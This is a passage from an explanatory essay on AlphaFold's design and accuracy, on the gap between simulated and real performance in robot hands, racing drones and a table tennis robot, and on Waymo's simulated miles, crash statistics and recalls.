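AlphaFold 1, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2018, calculated statistics from these alignments and passed them to a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The network predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be. Its predictions could contradict one another, so a separate procedure looked for a possible shape that fitted them as closely as it could. About six months after the contest, Hassabis recalls, the team realised that this design would never be accurate enough for biologists and started again. For the next six months to a year,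 the new system was much worse than the old one.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for sequences related to the protein and for measured structures of similar proteins, which it uses as templates if there are any. Its main network, the Evoformer, then works on two tables. One holds information about every position in each of the aligned sequences, and the other, called the pair representation, covers every pair of positions in the protein. For a protein of 300 amino acids, the pair representation has 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers.

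Each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks passes information between the sequence alignment and a table of position pairs. When two columns of the alignment vary together, the network updates the table's entry for that pair of positions. The table also influences which positions the network compares in the alignment, so a provisional guess about the protein's shape can help the network interpret a weaker pattern in the sequences.

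The network updates the pair table using three positions at a time. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. The network uses the entries for A–B and B–C to update the entry for A–C, which helps it learn distances that fit together in three dimensions.

The structure module turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected, so it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Standard physics software then corrects the chemical bonds. This is the only step that uses a conventional model of physical forces, and Jumper and colleagues found that it did not make the predictions more accurate.

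AlphaFold 2 also feeds its result back through the whole network several times, a process called recycling. The researchers extracted the structure implied by each block of the network to see how the prediction developed. For some proteins, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the protein's parts many times and needed nearly all the blocks.

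### Training on measured structures

During training, AlphaFold 2 predicts structures that biologists have already measured. Its main loss, the frame-aligned point error, compares the prediction with the measurement from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

average over all k and i of min(‖xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾‖, d)

Here xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom i as seen from amino acid k, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its measured position from the same viewpoint, and d is a cap on the error. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network predicts both halves exactly but gets the hinge wrong. From any amino acid, the atoms in its own half have no error and those in the other half have an error of at most d. The average error is therefore at most d/2, so the network gets credit for predicting each half correctly. Comparing the structures from only one viewpoint could make half the protein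 look completely wrong.

Other parts of the loss train the network to fill in hidden entries in the alignment and to estimate how accurate its prediction is for each amino acid. Biologists use these estimates to decide which parts of a predicted structure to trust. Training took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores.

The final version also learned from its own predictions, a procedure called self-distillation. The researchers first trained a network on measured structures, used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other proteins, and kept the most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures.

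Like self-play, self-distillation trains a system on its own output, but it has no equivalent of AlphaZero's search or the rules of a game to correct mistakes. If the first AlphaFold network is confidently wrong about a protein, the second learns the mistake. The procedure helps because the second network sees only parts of each protein and thinned-out alignments, so it has to make better use of the information that remains. Jumper and colleagues report that it improved accuracy considerably, although the network could already reach high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone.

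### How do researchers score a prediction?

The measured structures come from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Since 1994, researchers have run a contest every two years, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Competitors receive the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measurements.

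The main score is GDT_TS, usually shortened to GDT. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it as the average of four percentages, the shares of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of its measured position. If the four shares are 50%, 80%, 94% and 100%, the score is 81. By Bouatta and colleagues' rough guide, a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, 90 means the atomic details are right too, and anything above 95 means the prediction is as accurate as an experiment.

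| Contest | Program | Median GDT, all targets | Median GDT, targets with no known similar structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12, 2016 | Best entry | Not given | About 40 |
| CASP13, 2018 | AlphaFold 1 | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| CASP14, 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

The figures come from Bouatta and colleagues. At CASP13, AlphaFold 1 produced the best structure for 25 of 43 test proteins, and the next-best method did so for three. At CASP14, AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best program's was 2.8 Å. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets.

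CASP's proteins might have suited AlphaFold 2 by chance, so Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 protein chains that entered the PDB after the model's training cutoff and had no close match in its training data. The median error was 1.46 Å, somewhat larger than at CASP, partly because the measure covers whole chains, including how their parts fit together.

The PDB and CASP did much of what the rules do in Go. The PDB supplied the training examples and the right answers for scoring them, and CASP kept its test answers secret so that nobody could adjust a program to fit them. But the rules of Go can score any position a program reaches, while a computer can score a predicted structure only if someone has already measured that protein's structure.

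The measurements are imperfect as well. Proteins move, and *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) uses this movement to estimate the uncertainty in GDT scores, because small differences between good predictions may mean nothing. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the 2024 contest, CASP16, that predictions for most single proteins now agree with experiment about as closely as the experiments allow. For three targets, the comparison even helped an assessor suggest improvements to the measured structure. A Go program can keep showing its superiority by winning games, but a structure predictor's score is limited by the accuracy of the measurements it is compared with.

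### What remains difficult?

AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind presented in 2024, predicts the combined structure of proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. It replaces the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually removes the randomness. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found it only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. Predictions of how proteins fit together had improved enormously since 2020, but antibodies remained difficult, probably because an antibody and its target have no shared evolutionary history for the model to use.

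Many proteins also have more than one shape, or none. Hassabis says about 30% of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus are thought to be disordered, meaning they have no clear shape when they aren't interacting with something. CASP16 included ten targets with several distinct shapes. Its assessors counted five partial successes, but participants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target.

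Conditions inside a cell add to the difficulty. Many large proteins need other proteins, called chaperones, to fold efficiently. AlphaFold doesn't model that process or take temperature, acidity or other conditions as inputs. Jumper and colleagues describe its output as the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and most structures there come from crystallised proteins, which may behave differently from proteins in a living cell.

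Researchers can now predict, with partial success, how a small molecule attaches to a protein, which matters for drug discovery. At CASP16, AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å, though the proteins were already well studied. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor and did not improve when competitors received the measured structures.

By 2026, much of the work had moved outside DeepMind. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind did so after the program had largely done what it was built to do. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, released 1.1 billion predicted structures and ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. By Biohub's own account, ESMFold2 leads standard tests of how proteins and antibodies bind. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese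 team took several first places at CASP17 in late 2026 with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. They give rankings but no accuracy scores, so we can't tell from their report how much the remaining problems have shrunk.

### The price of the data

Folding had the huge search space and clear objective that Hassabis looks for, and a large body of data made up for the lack of an accurate simulator. The data took far more work to produce than AlphaZero's practice games. Even at an average of only three months per protein, measuring the 100,000 distinct proteins would have taken 25,000 years of work. After all that effort, experiments still covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a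 medium-sized protein in about a minute on one graphics processor, once it has the alignment of related protein sequences.

The sequence databases mattered too. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large collections, drawn partly from microbes in soil and seawater, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. The scores for most proteins barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, gives some idea of what happens with less data. Researchers can score RNA predictions with GDT and have tried similar networks on RNA. But at CASP16, almost all RNA predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already available, and the best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably the shortage of measured structures, since the PDB released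 only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. RNA may also be harder to predict for other reasons, so the comparison with proteins isn't a controlled experiment.

An experiment with drug companies' private data tests the effect more directly. Researchers further trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 unpublished structures of proteins bound to drug-like and other small molecules. Inc. Russia reports that the retrained model made highly accurate predictions for more than half of 1,056 test structures, up from about a third. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the work and cannot freely test the model. OpenBind, a British project, aims to measure 500,000 more such structures within five years.

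## What is lost when a simulator is only approximately right?

AlphaFold had no accurate simulator to learn from, so it learned from decades of laboratory measurements. Robotics has no comparable archive, and practice on real machines is slow and wears them out, so researchers often train robots in simulators they know are inaccurate. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a system trained in a simulator acts in the real world.

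*Fail2Progress* (2025) lists several sources of error: noisy, partial views from real cameras, delays and limits in real motors, objects that differ from their simulated versions, and inaccurate physics. *Physical AI* (2026) adds errors in how success is measured. For example, a simulator might count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

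### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how much a simulator's errors can matter. Suppose a system follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a policy that earned the full reward at every step would have a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

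If the simulator gets the rewards right and only its predictions are off, the lemma, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, becomes

|real value − simulated value| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε is the error in one step, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / (2 × 0.01²) = 4.95. A policy that scores the maximum of 100 in the simulator might therefore be worth only about 95 in reality. The term (1 − γ) is squared because an error can happen at any step and can reduce all the rewards that follow.

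A hypothetical robot earns reward for as long as it holds a cup. In the simulator the cup never slips, but in reality it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of slipping at each step, which corresponds to ε = 0.001. The robot has about a 5% chance of dropping the cup within 100 steps, and it earns nothing after a drop. Lobel and Parr use an abstract version of this case to show how large the error can get. The original formula slightly overstates this error because it in effect counts further slips after the cup has fallen. Their corrected formula gives an error of 4.72.

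The same one-step error matters far more in longer tasks:

| γ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Corrected bound | Corrected bound as a share of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 4.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 333 | 33% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 49,995 | 8,333 | 83% |

In the last row, the original bound is larger than the total reward available, so it is uninformative. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this compounding as the reason some researchers limit practice in a learned model to runs of fewer than ten steps.

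These bounds describe the worst case, in which a mistake is permanent. A drone that drifts ten centimetres off course can usually steer back. But if it was trained on inaccurate physics, its corrections can also take it further from the situations it was trained on, and *Physical AI* warns that every kind of gap between simulation and reality grows when each action depends on the results of earlier ones.

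### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma compares the same policy in the simulator and in reality. But training selects a policy for its high score in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this doubles the possible loss, because the simulator may score the selected policy too high and the best policy in reality too low. In the example above, the limit rises from 4.72 to about 9.4.

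Selecting policies by their simulator scores favours those the simulator overrates. Suppose that 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and that the simulator's score for each has a random error of typically about one point. The policy with the highest score will look about three points better than it is, because only a large error could have put it on top. Reinforcement learning also keeps adjusting a policy to raise its score. If a robot can reach its goal faster by passing through a badly modelled wall, the policy will tend to learn to do so. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a case in which navigation policies learned shortcuts through space that a real robot could not cross. It also cites a finding that less detailed simulators can produce policies that work better in reality, perhaps because these simulators contain fewer false details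 to exploit.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers can fit the simulator to the real machine, a process called system identification. They send the same commands to both, compare the movements, and adjust the simulated friction, masses and delays until the movements match. This corrects only effects the simulator already includes.

Domain randomisation compensates for an inaccurate simulator by varying its settings. Each practice run changes properties such as friction, object weights and lighting, so the policy cannot depend on one exact setting. If the variation is wide enough, the real world may look like one more variation. But a policy trained to work under many conditions may be slower or more cautious than one tuned to the true conditions.

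Engineers can also fine-tune a policy by continuing its training on the real system. This deals most directly with the gap between simulator and reality, but every trial takes real time and may break something. A common compromise is to run a few real trials, use them to correct the simulator, and do the extra training there.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI relied mainly on randomisation to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand's network had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*).

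The researchers first fitted the simulated hand to recordings of the real one. They then used automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulated world. It repeatedly sets one property, such as the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tests the network at that value. The range widens if the network does well and shrinks if it does badly. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real figure is about 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

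They measured the gap most carefully on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50, and the vision network's error in estimating the orientation of the Rubik's Cube from camera images.

| Test | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Block, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Block, automatic ranges, same amount of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
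| Block, automatic ranges, much more training | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Vision error without randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| Vision error with randomisation | 6.5° | 7.8° |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the second did five times better on the real hand, so a high simulated score alone was a poor guide to which policy would work.

The Rubik's Cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. It was then tested on fully scrambling a real cube, which is as hard as solving a fully scrambled one. In ten trials, it reached the halfway point in six and finished in two. The cube had built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the system used cameras for this instead, it never finished. The results are good evidence that skills can transfer from a simulator, but the robot hand was far from reliable and nowhere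 near superhuman.

Randomisation seems to have worked partly because the network had a memory and could adapt. In simulated tests, it flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice than on its first try, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. They could also tell from its memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The real hand also managed several moves while wearing a rubber glove or with some fingers tied together, though its training had included neither.

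### The Swift racing drone

A drone called Swift performed much better when its simulator was corrected with real measurements. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained the drone's control network for 50 minutes on one workstation, rewarding it for approaching the next gate and keeping that gate in view. The drone then flew the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position.

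The recordings revealed two sorts of error. The real forces on the drone differed from the simulated ones in a fairly predictable way, while the drone's estimates of its own position drifted more randomly. The researchers added both errors to the simulator and trained the network further in it, without randomising the drone's physics. They needed more than fifty seconds of real data in total, because they had already used other flight recordings to fit the simulator's aerodynamics.

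Swift, an autonomous racing drone, raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races, a modest lead, and set the fastest time, 17.47 seconds against 17.96 for the best human. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, though its camera took only a quarter as many images per second as theirs. The human pilots coped much better with changes in lighting and could often carry on after a crash.

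Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three other methods in simulation, including one trained with domain randomisation. All four completed the track under idealised conditions. With more realistic aerodynamics or position errors, none of the other three finished a single lap, while Swift slowed only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift because it had learned from real data. The other methods improved when they received the same data on position errors, but still could not finish reliably.

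### Robots against champions in 2025 and 2026

A later drone shows that randomisation can work in racing too. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology entered a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones and banned external position tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best official time was 16.59 seconds, while two of the champions recorded times between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in other heats. However, none of the three champions recorded a time against it, and in the final neither drone did.

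For most of its control networks, the Delft team varied nearly all the simulated drone's properties by 40% or 50%. For the fastest network, the team used narrower ranges for some properties, and it found a clear trade-off between speed and reliability. Simulated race times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision-based estimate of its position.

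People can still beat drones in races under other conditions. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that also raced without external tracking and lost to a human pilot. The pilot's best lap took 5.04 seconds, compared with 5.60 seconds for the drone.

Table tennis adds an opponent who tries to make every shot difficult. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* presents an amateur-level robot that won 13 of 29 matches against people after alternating between training in simulation and playing in the real world. Sony's robot Ace, described in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026), is much stronger. It learned from millions of simulated rallies, including self-play, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*.

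Particle News' *Sony's Ace robot reaches expert-level table tennis with wins over pros* reports that Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 and lost both of its matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that an improved Ace beat three of four new opponents that December and lost to one professional. Sony says Ace beat Miyuu Kihara, one of the world's top 25 players, in March 2026, according to Particle News. Ace's physical advantages include nine cameras around the court and a reaction time that Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* puts at about 20 milliseconds, compared with 230 for elite players.

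### Does simulation need the data it was meant to replace?

Journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that simulation can make AI far better than people at more complicated tasks. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he responds to a reader who argued that the world, like chess, follows simple rules, those of physics, so an AI could simulate it and practise there. Lee answers that building an accurate simulator requires a lot of real-world data, which AI would have to collect by the same slow methods as everyone else.

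One of his examples is an AI that designs a rocket by launching simulated ones. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders must decide what to leave out. To decide well, they need to know how rockets fail. Fuel may slosh in a tank and push the rocket off course, or someone may order a part that can't stand the heat. Engineers who understood such a failure well enough to simulate it could probably avoid it in the first prototype. But the simulator would leave out the failures nobody has thought of.

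His other example is an AI that plans a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Even a perfect model of how battles develop would need the right starting facts, such as where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have and whether the American public would support intervention. An AI cannot work these out from first principles, and China cannot run practice invasions to collect data.

A simulator may only have to be accurate enough for skills to transfer to the real world. Lee accepts this for simple mechanical tasks such as the Rubik's Cube, but says transfer gets much harder as tasks become more complex. Swift and Ace suggest that, at least for physical skills, transfer works on more complex tasks than he thought. Swift needed some real data, as Lee would expect, but far less than a human champion needs to learn to fly.

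A system trained in a simulator can outperform people only if the simulator's errors reduce its performance by less than the lead it would otherwise have. The drone-racing system Swift led by half a second in a race of about 17 seconds, so a slightly worse simulator could have kept it from setting the record. The same error would matter less in a task where a system could outperform people by more.

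The rocket example is more convincing. Randomisation can vary how strongly the fuel sloshes only if the simulator includes sloshing, and the Delft team's crash predictions failed because their simulator lacked an effect. Akkaya and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding random disturbances to stand in for physics they had not modelled, and the hand coped with the rubber glove. But a robot hand can drop a cube hundreds of times while engineers look for the cause, whereas losing even one rocket is expensive.

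Lee's argument is strongest where the outcome depends on what other people know and decide, as in running a company or negotiating a contract. A table tennis opponent can affect Ace only through the ball, so the simulator needs realistic shots but can leave out the player's thoughts. An invasion planner could randomise troop numbers, morale and foreign reactions, and look for a strategy that works across the whole range. But without real trials, the planner could not check that the range included the actual conditions.

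## Why did billions of simulated miles not settle driving?

By 2021, software from Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. Lee gives these figures in Understanding AI and puts the simulated distance at about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. But Waymo did not report its first million miles with no human driver until early 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

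Like Lee's rocket simulator, a driving simulator leaves out whatever its builders haven't thought of. It also can't show how often a car will crash on real streets.

### How driving simulators work

The simplest driving simulators replay recordings. A test car records the movements of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian around it. In the simulator, new software drives the test car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This works only while the new software drives much as the test car did. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind runs into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

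Engineers can also recreate known crashes in simulation. Waymo says its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

To make the surrounding traffic react, many simulators use a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model:

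acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed on an empty road, s the gap to the car in front, s\* the driver's preferred gap at the present speed, and a the car's maximum acceleration. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term approaches 1 and the car slows down. A simulated driver following this rule keeps a sensible distance but never waves anyone through or looks at a phone. Networks trained on recorded traffic can imitate people more closely, though most of their training data is ordinary driving.

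A real car also has to use cameras and other sensors to work out where everything is. Some simulators generate camera images with a video-game engine, while others rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and show it from new angles. Both methods are slow, and *Pictura* (2026) notes that neither can run nearly as many worlds at once as self-play requires, so the fastest simulators skip images and give the driving software a list of positions and speeds.

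Learned world models offer another way to generate sensor data. A network trained on driving recordings predicts what the sensors would pick up after each action, much as MuZero learned to predict the effects of its moves. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) and the Waymo World Model (2026) can also change the weather or add road users to a scene. But a convincing video of a rare event can show the wrong outcome. For example, a model trained on few recordings of cars entering deep water may wrongly predict when a car would lose its grip.

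### The long tail

The long tail is the many situations that are each very rare but together fairly common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, and each turns up once every 10 million miles on average. A car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. After 20 million miles, a fleet will have met each kind twice on average, but by chance it will never have met about 135 of them.

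A person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime would meet about 85 of these situations, nearly all for the first time. People usually cope because they already know what a flood or a police officer is.

The effect of a missing situation is easiest to see by writing the crash rate as a sum over all the kinds of situation:

crashes per mile = Σ fᵢqᵢ

where fᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile and qᵢ is the probability that it ends in a crash. Simulation is good at measuring qᵢ, since engineers can run a rare situation a million times. They need real driving to learn fᵢ. If they leave a situation out, the simulator in effect sets its contribution to zero. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles and causes a serious injury half the time adds 0.05 serious crashes per million miles. That is about five times the rate Waymo now reports for its whole service, but billions of simulated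 miles without the situation would never reveal it.

Other situations are hard to simulate even though they are easy to identify, such as Lee's example of a police officer directing traffic. A simulator can copy the officer's gestures, but the officer's next move depends on what he expects the car to do. Lee wrote that Waymo's cars had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and suspected that the company wasn't yet confident about freeways.

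### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Suppose people die at a rate of r per mile driven. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, the probability that it would cover n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than that, the probability must be no more than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles.

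Less serious crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. The table uses RAND's rate for deaths and Waymo's estimates of human crash rates on the streets where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
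| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. But RAND's number applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the fleet, including a crash in which a drunk driver hits a stationary robotaxi. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. Showing that they cause 80% fewer deaths would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

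The calculation also assumes that the same driver covers all the miles. At its recent pace of about four million miles a week, Waymo would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, and it would change its software during that time. The company pools the results from all its versions, as researchers often do when they study a safety feature such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest version.

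### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

The driverless total grew from 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, to more than 270 million a year later. Waymo compares its record with human driving in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police reports and estimates of how far people drive. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

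The totals in the first three rows below follow from Waymo's published reductions. All the figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
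| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but the way crashes are counted can also distort a comparison. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven cars in crashes. Comparing it with the number of crashes would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this error by counting the cars involved in crashes for both its own fleet and human drivers.

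Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The figures for serious injuries don't use the adjustment, but they rely on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown when it can't obtain the report in time.

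Robotaxis often drive empty between trips, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure and probably lowers the injury figures a little. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is almost the same as the reduction in injuries.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who argue that comparing new robotaxis with all cars on the road, including old ones, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking roughly halves front-to-rear crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, and that its own largest reductions are in other types. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from 2018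 to 2021. So the age of the cars explains little of the gap, though Waymo took part in this study too.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

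The results by city agree less well. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The measures differ because IIHS also counted minor crashes and used data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is also nearly three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, so the result for one city depends heavily on the human benchmark. In Austin, IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo, but the sample was small.

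*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This helps explain the much smaller reduction in the last row of the table. However well a robotaxi drives, it can't make the driver behind it pay attention, so other people's mistakes limit how far it can reduce crashes.

### School buses, floods and closed lanes

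Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that seem strange for such a careful driver. In late 2025, schools in Austin reported 19 cases of a Waymo failing to stop properly for a school bus, once just after a student had crossed in front of the car. Many of the cars stopped for the flashing lights and then drove on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Sometimes the software calculated that the waiting car might be blocking the bus, so it moved the car on.

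The school bus mistake came from two sensible rules that conflicted in a particular arrangement of vehicles. Any engineer could have thought of simulating a school bus, but even engineers who know every kind of object on the road can't list every way those objects might interact. Such combinations make the long tail of rare situations much longer.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis, a process that mostly consists of a software update. In December 2025 its safety chief told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus violations had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

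Three more recalls in 2026 involved situations that most drivers would recognise:

- In April an empty Waymo slowed down at a flooded section of a 40 mph road but failed to stop. Fox Business reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.
- Robotaxis drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, in Phoenix and San Francisco. Motor1 reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles, which Waymo kept off freeways while it worked on a fix.
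- A car was following a police officer's directions when something blocked its view of him, and it had a collision. Waymo recalled its cars in November to improve how they handle intersections where a person directs traffic.

The same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways after more cars had entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States and filed another recall over closed lanes, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed. Lee had identified police officers and freeways as weak points years before, and his diagnosis has held up well even though Waymo's crash rate is low.

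Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. If so, the car drove well even though it hit the child.

People also drive into floods and past stopped school buses, but recalls don't show how often. Still, a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one.

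### A billion miles of self-play

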